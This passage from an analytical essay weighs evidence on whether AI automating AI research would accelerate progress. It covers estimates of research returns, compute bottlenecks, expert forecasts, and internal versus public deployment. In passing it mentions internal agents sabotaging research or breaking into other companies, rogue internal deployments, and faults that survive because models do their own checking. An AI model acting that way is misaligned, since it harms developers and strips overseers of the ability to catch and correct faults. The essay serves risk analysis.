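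If *r* is 1.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that an endless series of them, including the first, would fit into about 29 months. That can't happen in practice, since the ninth doubling would take less than a month and a company may need longer than that just to train a model with the new methods. The AI Futures Project added training time to its forecasting model in mid-2026, which made very fast accelerations less likely in its forecasts.

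The threshold at *r* = 1 separates progress that keeps speeding up from progress that eventually slows down. Over a few years, though, narrowly crossing it has a limited effect. Ten doublings take 4.1 years if *r* is 1.07 and 6.4 years if it is 0.93. The difference between an *r* of 0.7 and one of 1.5 matters far more, and published estimates cover that whole range.

### Published estimates of *r*

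The best-known argument that the loop could sustain itself is Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). It concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, with *r* between 1 and 4. A later Forethought paper by Davidson and Houlden used a central estimate of 1.2.

The best data come from computer chess. Developers of the chess program Stockfish measure how much each update improves its play and record how many tests they run. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses these records to estimate an *r* of about 0.83, though the uncertainty range includes values above 1. Epoch AI's median estimates for four other kinds of software, including computer vision, were above 1, but each relied on a single average growth rate. For the American economy as a whole, *r* seems to be only about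 0.3, so software research is unusually productive even at 0.83.

| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI software | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

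The last two rows come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ho and Whitfill are themselves sceptical of such figures. They measured research effort by counting papers in each field, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields. Language models, for example, rely on a technique that owes much to computer vision. They also point out that economists designed the kind of model behind these figures for economies in which research grows by a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply it many times over.

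Forethought's forecasts of how dramatic an explosion would be rest on even weaker evidence. A reader of Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* objected that half the inputs to one important estimate came from guesses by five AI company employees, and worried that the formal presentation would make the guesses look like evidence.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that a single *r* obscures two requirements. AI must become able to do a growing share of research tasks, and it must get more done per chip on the tasks it can already do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit overall progress. If AI only becomes able to do more kinds of task, the same chips have to cover more work. Each requirement has its own *r*, and both must be above 1.

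Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. Both were above 1 in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs, though Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of cases, and at the central estimate, cutting them by about 6% would prevent an explosion. Estimates of how fast efficiency has been improving range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year.

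Growth in time horizons explained almost none of the uncertainty in the simulations. METR's measurements are therefore weak evidence about whether the feedback loop of AI improving AI will sustain itself, though they are good evidence that AI can do more research tasks. Data on how cheaply models do research they can already do would be much more informative, but companies publish little of it.

Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the loop is already strong enough. They measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimate that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by 15% for the loop to be strong enough. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. The company's staff reported that they had become four times as productive. If they were right, their productivity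 rose by about 9% per point. At 15% per point, they would have become about nine times as productive.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the actual gain was probably further below the threshold. But the threshold assumes that *r* is 1, and if *r* were 1.5, a gain of about 10% per point would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to rise, because models help more with research as they improve. The loop was probably not sustaining itself in mid-2026, but that is only weak evidence that it won't be in 2028.

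### Whether scarce computing power would break the loop

The calculations so far assume that research requires only thinking, but AI researchers also need chips for experiments. OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power for final training runs in 2024 and most of the rest for experiments, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. If a company gained a million AI researchers but no additional chips, most of the researchers would have to wait to test their ideas.

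Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power makes up about two-thirds of research spending. Under a standard economic formula, holding computing power fixed would cut the effective *r* to a third of its value. Their estimate for language models would fall from 1.89 to 0.63, and their other estimates would also fall below 1. If the first doubling took six months, the next two would take 9 and 13.5 months with an *r* of 0.63, instead of 4.3 and 3.1 months with an *r* of 1.89.

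The correction depends on how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and got opposite answers from two models. Researchers could easily replace computing power in the main model, but hardly at all in the one that allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments. They attribute part of the uncertainty to poor data and plan randomised trials.

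Eth and Davidson reply in their LessWrong summary that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so a company could run more experiments on the same chips each year. This reply works if small experiments reliably predict results in large models. However, Tadepalli cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that only about 2.6-fold of the nearly 7,000-fold gain in language model efficiency between 2012 and 2023 did not depend on scale. If most good ideas help only in very large models, researchers with a fixed number of chips may run out of ways to find them.

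Both sides usually assume a fixed stock of chips because they want to know whether software alone could cause an explosion. But the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI notes that progress could accelerate on much weaker assumptions if computing power grows too, so an *r* below 1 would not rule out acceleration.

A loop that needs new chips would be easier to see and stop than one that runs on software alone. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Scarce computing power would therefore weaken premise 4 as well as premise 3, since outsiders would have more time and more to observe. It would also give a company a reason to sell its models, because it would need the revenue to pay for chips.

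### The view that wide use matters more

Some researchers think the debate gives too much attention to AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will change society only as fast as people and organisations learn to use it, as happened with electricity. Erdil and Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in the same year, argue that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work across the economy, and much less from automating research and development.

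If they are right, public deployment has higher stakes than internal deployment. A highly capable internal model would change little until hospitals, banks and factories adopted it, and most of its benefits and harms would come from those uses. Society would also have years to notice problems. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. That is consistent with slow adoption, although AI may have improved too recently for the survey to capture its effects.

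The feedback loop may not need the wider economy to change. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones that most jobs require. Progress could accelerate in programming, mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers while most of the economy changed little. They consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration.

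If AI speeds up only some parts of AI research, the acceleration could be short. If a piece of software already runs at 50% of its theoretical maximum speed, AI can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect spurts in which AI rapidly improves some parts of training, followed by slowdowns when the parts it cannot improve limit progress.

Even so, narrow abilities can be dangerous without wide adoption. Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown software flaws before any hospital or bank had bought it. The economy-wide view is therefore persuasive about where most economic value will arise and about harms such as bad advice and fraud, but much less so about hacking, sabotage of AI research or a seizure of power, which might take only a few users with enough computing power.

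### Forecasts of automated research and their record

Developers expect automated research soon. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. The first date has passed, and OpenAI could fairly say it met that target, because agents that can finish week-long projects with clear goals, but need people to choose the problem, fit the description reasonably well. The word "intern" is too vague for anyone to prove that the target was missed. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028 at 60%.

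The AI Futures Project forecasts an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder. A company has one when it would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates its date with a simple method. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo guesses that AI made coding at the leading companies about twice as fast in mid-2026, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make coding 20 times as fast. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months, giving a date of roughly spring 2028. If coding were already four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff had reported, the same method would give a date about eight months earlier.

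The project also compares events with its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and judges that progress has been about 70–90% as fast. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. These dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that governments don't slow it down, so the project would expect the actual dates to be later. Even with an Automated Coder, people might still have to decide which experiments are worth running.

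The methods agree fairly well, but they share some authors, who chose the inputs by judgement. One author found the forecasting model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 too confident and lowered it to 60%. Forecasters also change their minds often. FutureSearch notes that Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland pushed back their dates for human-level AI during 2025, then brought them forward in early 2026. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, every forecaster in its sample who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

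Larger panels give much later dates, though for a broader milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and the public between 20 April and 11 May. Respondents forecast the arrival of AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

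AI could automate AI research long before it could do every lawyer's and accountant's job, so a date of 2050 for the broad milestone is compatible with 2028 for the narrow one. The panel's shorter-term forecasts are easier to check, and they underestimated the pace of progress. Experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour tasks 80% of the time. METR reported 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed. The median expert did not expect eight hours until 2030. According to the METR figures that Tadepalli uses, these time horizons have doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023, and at that rate models would reach eight hours in autumn 2026.

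The other groups' forecasts were little better. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours by 2028. The public expected 3 hours by the end of 2026, which Mythos Preview had already passed in May, and did not expect 8 hours until 2037.

The panel has been more cautious than the developers from the start. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The experts' forecasts differed from each other by about as much as each expert was uncertain about their own.

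The panel's record on time horizons is a good reason to distrust its later dates, but that record only partly applies to automated research. The forecasts that proved too slow concerned a benchmark made up mostly of software tasks. Research also requires choosing good directions, and METR still found models weak at such judgement in November. Full automation within two years is therefore a serious possibility, but it would be a mistake to rest the whole case on it.

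### What survives under different forecasts

The table shows what happens to each premise under three forecasts: AI fully automates AI research within two years, it steadily takes over more of the work while people keep the hardest parts, or shortages of chips, data or good judgement hold it back for a decade or more.

| Premise | Full automation within two years | Steady partial automation | Long bottlenecks |
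|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The strongest models are internal first | Holds, and the lead may grow quickly | Holds, with a moderate lead | Holds, but rivals' public models may close the gap |
| 2. Internal models have more access | Holds, and people can check little of the work | Holds | Holds, but people can check more |
| 3. Faults and advantages compound | Strong, if models also run the checks | Moderate | Weak |
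| 4. Outsiders learn too late | A short delay may cover several generations | Often true | True of single incidents, less so of trends |
| 5. Internal use has higher stakes | Plausible | Depends on unknown rates | Unlikely |

Premises 1 and 2 don't depend on forecasts. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before the public had anything like it, and internal agents already have access that customers' agents lack. The break-in at Hugging Face didn't require automated research either. METR's finding about small rogue deployments described early 2026, and only its warning about more robust ones was a forecast.

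The expected size of the lead depends on the forecast. If time horizons doubled every month, a three-month delay would make the internal model's time horizon eight times as long as the public model's.

The forecast makes more difference to the total harm from a compounding fault when the fault is more likely to survive from one generation of models to the next. Suppose a company produces two generations in two years if bottlenecks persist, six with steady progress, and 24 with full automation. If a subtle fault has a 66% chance of surviving each generation, as in the earlier example, its total harm averages 1.7 times its first-generation harm over two generations, 2.7 times over six, and 2.9 times over 24. Later generations add little because the fault has usually disappeared by then. If the chance of survival is 95%, the totals are 2.0, 5.3 and 14 times.

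In the earlier comparison, a fault had to do ten times its first-generation harm before internal use was as bad as public use. Here, that happens only with 24 generations and a 95% chance that the fault survives from each generation to the next, so speed alone is not enough. Full automation could bring about both conditions, because models would build each generation faster and do most of the checking that might catch the fault.

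A decisive advantage for one company depends even more on the loop. Suppose two companies have the same chips, but one automates its research three months before the other. After the first three months, the leader's software is about 1.4 times as good, whether *r* is 0.7 or 1.5. After two years, the lead has shrunk to 1.2 times if *r* is 0.7 but grown to 4 times if *r* is 1.5. Even a fourfold lead might not last, because the follower could steal or copy the leader's work. Without a self-sustaining loop, a company would need another way to get a decisive lead, such as buying far more chips than its rivals.

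*Beware delaying public deployment* assumes the fast scenario when it ranks the stakes of internal use above those of public use. The ranking does not follow for a model that writes most of a company's code while people still choose the experiments and check the important results.

If bottlenecks last for a decade, public use is probably more dangerous than internal deployment. Internal agents could still sabotage work or break into other companies, and employees could still misuse helpful-only models. But people would have time to find inherited faults, and rivals would have time to catch up. Meanwhile, the number of customers' agents would keep growing, which would increase exposure to fraud, hacking and mistakes.
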